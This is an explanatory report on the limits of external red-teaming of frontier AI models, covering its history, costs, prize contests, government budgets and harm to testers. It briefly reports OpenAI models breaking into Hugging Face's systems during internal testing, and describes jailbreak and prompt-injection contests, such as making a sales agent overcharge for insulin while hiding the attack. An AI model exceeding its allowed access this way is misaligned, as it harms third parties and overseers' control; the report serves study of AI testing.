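# The limits of external red-teaming of frontier AI: cost, dangerous findings, harm to people, and how well tests predict behaviour after release

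## What external red-teaming is and which limits its practitioners admit

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model or product by people who do not work for its developer. The testers try to get the system to do what it should not, such as helping someone build a weapon or giving away private data, and they report what worked. Companies that build the most capable models, called frontier models, commission this work before major releases and describe it in a system card, a document published with the model that covers its testing and risks. OpenAI has brought in outside testers since DALL-E 2, its 2022 image generator, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). This white paper is the company's own account of how it runs such tests, and it lists six limits.

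### Origins

The name "red team" goes back to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game for officers that the Prussian army adopted in 1812 (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Blue pieces stood for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. Computer security later took up the practice. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same job.

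AI developers then quickly adopted the practice. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had a military or security background. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise, and a 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times.

The term "red-teaming" has broadened, and some people now use it for automated runs that closely resemble ordinary benchmarking, where a model answers a fixed set of questions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement over whether red-teaming works to this loose usage. Red-teaming usually aims for coverage, a view of everything that could go wrong with a system, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says the field lacks a coherent theory of how to achieve it.

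A company's own staff can also red-team. They can start earlier than outsiders, and they are the practical choice when trade secrets or legal problems keep outsiders away. Outsiders know things the company doesn't, such as details of regional politics or laboratory work, and have less reason to go easy on the product. Either group can work by hand or automate, usually by having one AI model write attacks in bulk and another grade the results. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers tended to repeat known tricks or invent new ones that failed. It also presents a method to fix this, so the weakness may well have shrunk since.

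### Who does the work

Some testers are individual experts. In 2023, OpenAI sought specialists in fields from chemistry to child safety for its Red Teaming Network. It offered pay for each project, required non-disclosure agreements and told applicants that even five hours a year would be useful.

Specialist organisations run narrower, deeper tests. SecureBio, for example, tests how useful models would be to someone planning biological harm. Government institutes do similar work, sometimes with access that nobody else gets. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute unreleased safeguard prototypes and model variants with some guardrails removed to test its biological safeguards. "Safeguards" here means everything meant to stop harmful use: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. The institute looked for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce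 what its safeguards should block, and a universal one works across a range of forbidden requests.

Some of this testing examines models in a form the public does not get. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the testers switched off the cyber safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and they warn that the results do not describe public deployment. Production behaviour, meaning what a released model does with real users, also depends on its safeguards, tools and updates.

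External red-teaming also takes place in large public contests. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, has run 19 since September 2024 and paid out over $1 million in prizes. Contestants look for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, meant to make it act against its user. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages in the November 2026 contest. Of those messages, 157,308 broke a model, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result) of 2.8%. This rate depends on the attackers as much as on the model. Only 1,179 contestants, about one in four, broke any model, and the rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant.

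### One campaign from start to finish

A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with a set scope, group of testers, model version and period. OpenAI's campaign for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could listen and speak, is a useful example because the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the details.

The company's staff first choose the risks to test by asking what could go wrong, for whom, and who or what would cause it. They then recruit testers suited to those risks. For GPT-4o, the new risks came from speech, such as impersonating someone or identifying a stranger from a recording. OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries.

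Next comes access. From early March to late June 2024 the testers worked on a series of snapshots, fixed and often unfinished versions of the model. Ten people tried early versions that could manage only a single exchange. Thirty then worked on versions with the first safeguards in place, and 65 on later ones with better safeguards. In the last phase 65 testers used the final candidates through the iPhone app, much as a customer would. (Which version testers get, and for how long, has a large effect on what they can find.)

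Testers may explore freely or follow a set plan. Ahmad and colleagues have each external tester record the prompt and response, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. OpenAI's staff then review the records and decide whether an example breaks an existing policy or the company needs a new one.

In the best-known finding from this campaign, GPT-4o in rare cases imitated the user's voice without being asked to. The system card says only that this came up "during testing", while the white paper credits red-teaming. A model that can copy a voice from a short sample is an obvious tool for fraud, and the imitation is unsettling even when nobody means any harm. OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few preset voices and built a separate classifier that monitors the output as the model produces it and ends the conversation if the voice deviates from the preset one.

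In OpenAI's own evaluation, the classifier had a recall of 1.0, so it missed none of the deviations. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so about one in 25 of the English conversations it cut off, and one in 20 of the others, had no deviation. The classifier protected users, but the model itself still had the flaw, so a tester with only the bare model would have reached a different verdict from one with the app.

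The final step turns findings into tests that a computer can repeat. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many variations on testers' prompts, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote each one. OpenAI still reuses earlier findings in this way. Its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the new model to make sure they no longer work. Repeating tests is cheap and catches old failures when they return, but it cannot find kinds of failure that no one has thought of yet, so the next model still needs human testers.

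### OpenAI's six limits

The first limit listed in the white paper is that findings go out of date. A red-teaming campaign tests particular versions of a system at particular times, and developers keep changing their models and products after launch. A month later, a problem that testers reported may be gone, and one they never saw may have appeared. This is a problem of predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts what happens later outside the test.

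Ahmad and colleagues call external red-teaming "resource intensive" in both time and money, and say smaller organisations may not be able to do it at scale. They suggest repeatable tests as a way to get more out of each campaign.

Red-teaming can also harm testers, who have to think like attackers and spend hours with harmful material. The paper lists psychological harm and lower productivity as possible results, and is particularly concerned about people from marginalised groups. It recommends mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, but gives no evidence on how well any of these work.

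Red-teaming findings can themselves be dangerous. A new jailbreak is a good example of an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads and lets someone cause harm. To limit this risk, the white paper proposes tight control over who sees what, together with responsible disclosure. Responsible disclosure usually means coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports a flaw privately and publishes it only after the developer has had time to fix it.

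The fifth limit gets little attention elsewhere. Testers often have research or business interests, and early access to an unreleased model gives them a head start on everyone else. Ahmad and colleagues call this "picking early winners". It is hard to avoid because the people best able to test a model's chemistry abilities mostly have a stake in chemistry. The 2023 call for the Red Teaming Network listed "no conflicts of interest" among its criteria, and its non-disclosure agreements limit what testers can reveal, but testers can still plan a study or a product around abilities that competitors will learn about only when the model is released.

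The same problem now applies to whole organisations. In November 2026 OpenAI named four groups that would assess its models from inside the company, and the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. One of the four, Apollo Research, promotes its own product on its website. The white paper's concern covers this sort of stake, though the product is no sign of misuse. The size of the advantage is still a guess. Measuring it would require comparing what early testers published or sold with the output of similar people who had to wait, and the white paper has no such comparison.

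The last limit is the expertise needed to judge what a model produces. In 2024 this was mostly a worry about the future. By late 2026, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Testers can still grade such a model on questions with an answer key, but open-ended red-teaming has no key, and a tester who knows less than the model may not be able to tell a dangerous answer from a confident mistake. Testers with enough expertise to tell the difference are scarce and presumably expensive to hire.

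All six limits are plausible, but the list is a developer's description of its own practice and contains no measurements, such as a budget, a count of distressed testers or an estimate of how quickly findings become outdated. OpenAI's public summary, published the same day, includes only three of the six, leaving out cost, harm to participants and early access. OpenAI may have omitted these to save space, but they are also the three that raise awkward questions about how a company treats its testers and competitors.

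### The charge of security theater

Outside critics such as Feffer and colleagues go further. They argued in 2024 that when companies or regulators offer AI red-teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They reviewed six exercises, some with outside testers, and about 100 research papers. None of the exercises led the developer to hold back the model or came with a full account of its cost, and only three came with public examples of the harmful outputs. They warned that without clear follow-up, red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process". They also noted that an internal team has reasons not to recommend blocking a release, while an external team may recommend it but cannot enforce it.

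This evidence covers an early period and comes from cases the researchers found by searching public reports. They acknowledge that companies may do more in private. The finding that none stopped a release is also weaker than it sounds, because a developer that fixes a problem has less reason to stop the release. In all six cases, red-teaming turned up harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers criticise the use of red-teaming as reassurance, without claiming that it finds nothing.

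Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams mostly attack a finished model and seldom ask whether anyone should have built the product or how people will use it. Military red teams, by contrast, were supposed to question a plan before anyone carried it out. Majumdar and colleagues call AI red teaming "performative" unless someone tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks the fixes. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have already made headlines.

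Developers reply that nobody should expect so much of external red-teaming. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as one tool among several, alongside automated red-teaming, benchmarks, third-party assessments and research on AI's effects. They even cite Feffer and colleagues to support their point that it is not a panacea.

There is evidence that external testers' findings can change a product. The voice classifier is one example, and a newer one comes from SecureBio. In October 2026 it tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the external biological filters switched off, on requests for help in evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The model refused 2.1% of them. After SecureBio reported this, and before the public release on November 17, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, so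 the fix repaired a second line of defence.

The reply doesn't settle who has to act on a finding, since OpenAI fixed this one by choice. The white paper itself calls for thresholds set by outsiders and for accountability over the risks that testers discover, which is close to what the critics want. Some testers have also concluded that external red-teaming is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that level of access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces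 new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What could test the list

Budgets, grants and pay rates can show what outside testing costs and how much scarce expertise adds. Testers may describe harm in interviews and surveys, including moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame from doing or witnessing acts that violate one's own values. Measuring distress before and after the work is a better way to separate its effect from how someone already felt. OpenAI's list covers only participants, so evidence of harm to bystanders has to come from incident reports. The main evidence on information hazards is what people decided to publish or withhold, but misuse that someone prevented leaves no trace.

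Studying how findings go out of date takes more kinds of evidence than studying the other limits. Release records show which snapshot the testers had and how it differed from the product. Statistical methods can bound how much a limited number of attempts reveals about use by millions of people. Experiments can check for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Researchers can compare a forecast with what happened only by observing deployed models.

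## Spending records: what outside testing costs

The main costs of an outside test are the experts' time, prizes, computing, test environments, secure access to the model, and the developer's staff who sort the findings. Published figures partly cover the first four, although expert time is usually given in hours without a wage, and the best computing figures come from tests of ability rather than red-teaming. Secure access and sorting are harder to price. OpenAI's white paper gives no figure for either, and the UK and US governments do not list them separately in their testing institutes' budgets.

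Prizes are the easiest cost to look up because contests have to advertise them, but they are a small part of the total cost, as the records of Gray Swan's contests show.

### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan opened its Arena, the website that hosts its public contests, in September 2024. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Fortune that most AI applications were chatbots then, and that they were bad at following their own policies. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first contestants found it fairly easy to jailbreak models from every developer. They often jailbroke open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had spent far more on safeguards, took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

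Developers have since made their models much harder to break. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the Arena for AI agents, which browse the web and take actions on a user's behalf. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the accompanying contest, which offered $300,000 in prizes and was Gray Swan's largest so far. Contestants had to attack the agents by prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a web page or forum post. This takes much more technical skill than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer.

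Fredrikson says the pool of people able and willing to do such work has shrunk. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. The Arena's chat channel grew to about 15,000 people and has not lost members since, but Fredrikson told Kahn that it "definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people interested.

Membership of a chat channel is a poor measure of how many people can attack an agent, so the claim rests mostly on Fredrikson's judgement. He is well placed to know, but his company supplies skilled testers to developers and benefits if customers think they are scarce. He also says an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. Gray Swan now runs beginners' challenges, offers training certificates and invites top performers to work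 on real testing projects, but someone has to pay for this training before it produces any findings.

Test environments are another expense. Gray Swan builds realistic simulations, attacks them itself, brings in third parties to look for ways out, and monitors what the agents do inside. Cutting this spending would be risky, since OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, sometimes using models without guardrails. Participants must pass vetting and sign non-disclosure agreements, which adds costs beyond any prizes.

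### Prize money per successful attack

A contest that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 left unusually good records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. In one scenario, contestants had to get a pharmaceutical sales agent to sell insulin for at least $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35. The prize pool was $171,800, so the prize money per successful attack was:

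$171,800 ÷ 62,000 ≈ $2.77

The same pool works out at about 10 cents per attempt, or $7,800 per model. These figures leave out the cost of most of the work, which makes outside testing look almost free.

The largest omission is probably the contestants' time. If each of the 1.8 million attempts took one minute, contestants spent 30,000 hours and earned an average of about $5.73 an hour in prizes. One minute is a guess, and contestants who used scripts may have spent less time, but few security professionals would work for that rate. The organisers also gave prizes for speed, volume and being the first to break a model, so a slower contestant could work many hours and win little.

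The prize pool does not cover the cost of running the contest either. The organisers wrote the 44 scenarios by hand, each with simulated tools, an adversarial goal and detailed success criteria. AI judges assessed submissions first, and AISI experts were available for appeals that needed a closer look. Public money therefore presumably paid for part of the judging.

The total of 62,000 successful attacks also includes near-duplicates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one attack template with a blank for the harmful request. With only that request changed, the template worked for 58% of the tested behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. A developer would learn about as much from the template's first few successes as from all of them.

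To turn the results into a benchmark, the researchers applied a stricter judge and kept at most five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. This left 4,700 attacks, which would raise the prize money per attack to about $37. That figure is probably too high because the cap likely excluded many good attacks. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the benchmark could hold at most 4,840 attacks, so almost every pairing must have reached its limit.

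*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, with more careful counting, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers had 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or $4.63 in prizes per success. Even this count is generous, because an attack that differs from another by one comma counts as new.

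The two contests differed too much for the rise from $2.77 to $4.63 to be read as inflation in the price of an attack. The later contest used different models and scenarios. In nearly all of those scenarios, the attacker also had to hide the attack from the user, which made the task harder because the agent's final reply could give no sign that anything had gone wrong. The average prize per participant was about $86 in both contests.

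Averages don't show how unevenly the work was spread. Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A sponsor is in effect paying to attract those few people, but has to run a contest for hundreds to find them. If skilled attackers are becoming scarcer, as Fredrikson says, attracting them will cost more.

The contest also suggests how much work sorting the findings would take. Contestants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. If a developer's staff spent five minutes on each success, they would need about 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person. In practice they would group similar attacks and read a sample, but somebody would still have to decide which ones reveal a new weakness and what to do about it.

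### How better safeguards raise the price

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took them 10 minutes and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

The task changed as well as the time it took. The expert testing the first system only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the testers of the second had to develop a new jailbreak. Companies had added layers of defence, including training models to reason about safety rules and real-time monitoring of conversations, and an attack has to get past all of them at once. Developers had also put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks, so testers' old methods stop working and new ones are harder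 to find.

If attempts are independent, and each costs *c* and has the same chance *p* of success, the expected cost of the first success is *c*/*p*. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the attack success rate was 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, so a contestant would expect to need about 12 attempts against the first model and 200 against the second. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn as they go, but successes in this contest rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model.

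The formula covers only successful searches. A tester who gives up after six hours costs nearly as much as one who finds a jailbreak after seven. As safeguards improve, more of the budget goes on failed searches, and a developer may find it hard to tell whether a search failed because the safeguard was strong or because the tester was weak.

Seven hours is still not much. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, the expert's time would have cost about $33 for the first system and $1,400 for the second, which any frontier developer can afford. Keeping people on hand who can do this work, and repeating it for each risk and each new version, costs more. The extra time is also partly the purpose of safeguards, because attackers have to spend it too. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

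AISI says only that the 40-fold increase was between two leading systems, although the UK government described it when the report came out as one "between model generations", which sounds like successive models from the same company. The figure also covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Jailbreaks for other kinds of request were often much easier to find, and some recent systems could be jailbroken with basic, publicly available techniques. Models whose weights are public are harder still to protect, because users can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any monitors. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the effort needed to find one depends heavily on the target.

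These results cover models released up to October 2025. If a company has kept improving its defences since then, testers may now need much longer to get past them, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

### Government budgets

*DSIT Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (2025), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The department says the £60 million is meant to maintain current operations. A flat budget buys fewer findings if each one takes longer, so AISI would have had to narrow its choice of targets or find savings elsewhere. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing and research. The announcement gives no yearly schedule, so the new funding is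 hard to compare with the earlier plan.

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a much smaller budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more money, puts CAISI's share at $10 million of the $55 million for AI work at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's share is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

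*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out NIST's request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, partly to test commercial AI systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Congress was still working on the budget in June 2026. Even the full amount would be about a third of what AISI gets. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, which makes it difficult for anyone outside government to judge what its funding buys.

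The two budgets indicate the scale of spending but not the price of red-teaming. AISI tested more than 30 systems in its first two years, but it also studies whether models can copy themselves, how persuasive they are and how people come to depend on them emotionally. Dividing its budget by the number of systems would therefore overstate the cost of testing each one. A government that wants its own experts, with enough standing to get unreleased models from developers, seems to need tens of millions a year, far more than a $300,000 prize pool.

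### What automation saves

Automation makes tests cheaper to repeat. Dziemian and colleagues turned their contest's results into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, which testers can run against the next model without paying more prize money. Much of the contest's judging was also automated. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge scored whether the agent's final reply concealed the attack. Most scenarios used both checks.

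The computing still costs money, and agents use far more of it than chatbots do, because they work through many steps and may read hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) per task. The best-documented costs come from tests of ability. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. At that price, the computing for the 271,588 attempts in the later Gray Swan contest would have cost about $500,000. The attempts were almost certainly much cheaper, since each gave the agent only a single turn, but even a tenth of that price would have brought the total to about $50,000, more than all the prizes.

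*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of $163 for one run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. The cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model. For recent frontier models, one run of the same benchmark costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a team developing a system may need dozens of runs.

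Even these published costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one run, listed at $489.29, as $41.76. The listed figure was nearly 12 times too high because of how the leaderboard accounted for cached prompts, which are text that a model has already processed and that is billed at a discount when reused.

Engineers' time is easy to overlook. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a full week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that cut this to hours and let them run tests on hundreds of machines at once. Even with this software, one of their test agents had access to data it should not have seen, and they had to exclude the results after spending a significant amount on the runs. An AI tool that inspected the logs helped them find the problem, so automation can also reduce the work of checking, though a person still had to decide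 that the results were unusable.

The tests also need updating, because stored attacks become less useful as developers train against them. Dziemian and colleagues point out that new attacks have easily beaten defences that once blocked everything in a test. They planned to repeat their contest with new scenarios and current models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection AI, lists further rounds in 2026, up to August. Replaying old attacks therefore saves less than its price suggests, because someone has to keep paying for new ones.

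Developers could instead have AI invent the new attacks. OpenAI complained in 2024 that automated attackers mostly repeated known tricks, but models have improved enormously in the two years since. Gray Swan has its own automated attacker, Shade, which developers have used to evaluate frontier models. If Shade could do everything that human contestants can, developers would have little reason to pay for both. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers Shade, yet the company also co-sponsored the $300,000 contest for people. This is decent evidence that human attackers still find something worth paying for, but it isn't conclusive, because a contest also brings publicity and helps a sponsor meet potential hires.

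### Who cannot afford it

The largest developers can pay for all of this. OpenAI's white paper raises concerns about smaller organisations, and *EarlyEval* says that many practitioners cannot afford frequent testing of agents. University researchers who can afford the computing may still have no way to test unreleased models, or models with their safeguards switched off. People who work in less common languages or in poorer countries may know about failures that nobody at a developer would think to look for, but they are among the least likely to have a budget for testing.

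Developers can reduce the cost of outside testing by sponsoring a contest together, because the organisers can build each scenario once and use it on every model. In the $40,000 contest, the prizes came to about $3,100 per model. Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on that developer's models and gave AISI and CAISI the full set. It also published the test software, so outsiders can try their own attacks without building an environment first. Most of the successful attacks are unpublished, however. The 95 that are public were all made against an open model, and researchers who want to test a model on the full benchmark have to ask Gray Swan to run it.

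In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes financial gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, and a separate network of specialists who can join red-teaming when the company's own team lacks the right language or technical knowledge. The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs do not have to test a product or produce a particular result for Microsoft. That protects their independence better than a contract would, although a lab that hopes for a second gift may still hesitate to embarrass the company.

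The gifts are modest. NYU received $25,000 for research on the long-term effects of highly capable language models (NYU, 2026), and the University of Washington received the same sum for work on AI safety and security, according to the university (Pistorius, 2026). If the other 16 gifts were the same size, the total would be $450,000. A $25,000 gift would pay for about 150 runs of SWE-bench Verified at the median price, with nothing left for salaries. It would not have covered the computing costs of Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard or the prizes in the smaller of the two agent contests.

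A gift of this size can still help a group that already has staff and a research plan. It could pay for a student's project in a language that Microsoft's team does not speak. But Microsoft's announcement does not specify any amount of computing or model access for the labs, and a university team without access to a model before its release can only test what the public already has.

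## Interviews and surveys: what testers report about the work

OpenAI's white paper lists harm to testers as a limit of red-teaming but gives no evidence of how common it is. Researchers have interviewed red-teamers about their work in two studies, one of which also included a survey. Few of the participants were outside testers of the kind that frontier developers hire, so the answers are only a rough guide to external red-teaming.

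### The AURA study

For *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a team from the University of Minnesota and Microsoft Research surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 between June and August 2023. The participants were content moderators (who review what users post online), data labellers (who sort examples for training AI models) and red-teamers. Many did more than one of these jobs. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming.

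The team recruited participants through technology companies, their suppliers and personal referrals. Of the 67 survey respondents, 52 were full-time employees, 14 were full-time contractors and one worked part-time. The survey therefore missed contest entrants, volunteers and experts who test a model for a few days between other jobs.

The nine red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content they tested, and their median unbroken stretch was 1.5 hours a day. In the whole sample, most people spent 30 to 40 hours a week, and the median unbroken stretch was 3.5 hours a day. The red-teamers' material was no milder, however, and eight of them dealt with hate speech, self-harm and misinformation.

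The results on symptoms combine all three jobs. Average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good", and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare. People who spent more hours a week with the content slept worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did those who worked longer without a break (0.43). With correlations this size, exposure could account for less than a fifth of the differences in sleep, and it may not have caused any of them. Some respondents described much worse effects. One spoke of scarring their brain for money, and another could no longer watch programmes about violence or danger to children. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether either was a red-teamer.

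The interviews are more useful here because some of the interviewees clearly were red-teamers. One had to read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then bring the language back to the team. Another liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". A third, who tested only occasionally, found that a walk or a game of Tetris was enough after a disturbing image, but thought that someone testing for six and a half hours a day would find it very hard. Red-teamers also worried about workload, and one said their team was "always overbooked".

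All 67 survey respondents had access to professional support such as therapy. Five of the nine red-teamers had used it, compared with 43 of the other 58. Zhang and colleagues conclude that red-teamers underuse support, but nine people are too few to establish this. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. The interviews suggest two possible reasons for low use. One person did not feel affected enough to use the support, and another said the well-being sessions were not open to staff of outside suppliers.

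### How employers treat testers and their findings

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Two worked for independent testing firms and five were university researchers. Most of the others worked for technology companies.

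Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. A tester at an outside firm said there was some guidance in meetings, but "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". A company developing an AI therapy tool gave more support to the users who helped test it. When one of them seemed distressed, staff met the person face to face and arranged a counsellor.

Several testers found their employers' reaction to their results stressful. One outsourced team tested an AI system for weather prediction. Managers liked the disaster reports the team fabricated and considered using them for promotion on social media. The team later managed to pause the sensors connected to the system. Once the testers exposed a flaw in the system's architecture, the managers were furious and ordered them to stop. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the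 defenders should win, because this would avoid trouble later. The testers in both cases worked for outside firms, so being external did not protect them from this pressure.

Red-teamers also tended to have little authority. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. A woman at an e-commerce company said managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. According to her, one man had said the work affected his sex life, a manager said it could affect men's physical health, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This allegation comes from one person at one company. Ren and colleagues make the broader claim that women, students and recent graduates frequently do red-teaming, but their sample is weak support for the part about women, since 15 of the 17 interviewees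 were men.

They also conclude that red-teaming generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than red-teaming ordinary software, which may be true, but they had no comparison group of software testers. One company tester they interviewed, however, called the work "very meaningful" because he was using attack techniques to evaluate a system without stealing anything.

### Playing the wrongdoer

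Unlike content moderators, who judge material that other people have made, red-teamers have to get the model to produce it. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, see this as a separate source of harm. The tester may have to think like a harasser or a sex trafficker, work out what that person would ask for, and then judge how harmful the answer is. Testers with a more sinister imagination get better results, so they can come to feel ashamed of doing the job well. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with undercover police work, where officers who keep breaking rules for a good cause can suffer a "loss of self".

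Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call red-teaming "interactional labor" because the tester and the model produce the harmful material together. They argue that taking part in something distressing can harm people differently from watching it. US veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers also have raised rates of depression and anxiety.

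This damage is usually called moral injury, an idea psychologists developed largely through work with soldiers. It involves guilt and shame, whereas in the more familiar kind of trauma a person stays afraid after a threat has passed. The guilt and shame can come from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent a wrong, and red-teamers could be at risk in all three ways. They write the request, they read the result, and if managers ignore a finding, they may have to watch the product go on sale with the flaw still in it.

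Pendse and colleagues argue that vile chatbot output can hurt testers even when they know the situation isn't real. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual learner, though they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker when they communicated with her only by text, as testers do in much red-teaming. The experiment also measured stress during the task, whereas moral injury is a lasting condition.

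The tester who preferred prepared prompts is better evidence for the argument, because their relief came from not having written the prompts. However, when Zhang and colleagues presented the problems they had identified to 14 people in workshops, moral injury was among the three that participants were least inclined to accept as accurate. Nearly all of them were moderators, data annotators, content designers or managers, and one was a volunteer AI tester, so the result is weak evidence about red-teamers either way.

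The case for moral injury also rests on fewer independent sources than it seems to. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, the paper by Pendse and colleagues, and *AURA*. The essay reports no new data, and both it and the paper rely on *AURA* and on a Boston Globe article by two people who had done red-teaming. The claims have also become stronger. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they "could feel" about themselves, but the later paper by Pendse and colleagues says that they "felt" worse.

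The risk must also depend on the task. Someone who spends a week getting a model to write child abuse material is doing very different work from a contestant in Gray Swan's Arena who persuades an AI sales agent to overcharge for insulin. No study has compared the two, but there is little reason to expect moral injury from the insulin task.

### Using moderators to estimate the harm

Nobody knows what share of red-teamers the work harms. Finding out would require a fairly complete list of people who do it, and a comparison group of similar people who don't. Both interview studies recruited whoever they could reach. This could make the work look safer than it is, because people who left in distress are hard to find. It could also make the work look more harmful than it is, because people who had a bad experience may be keener to talk.

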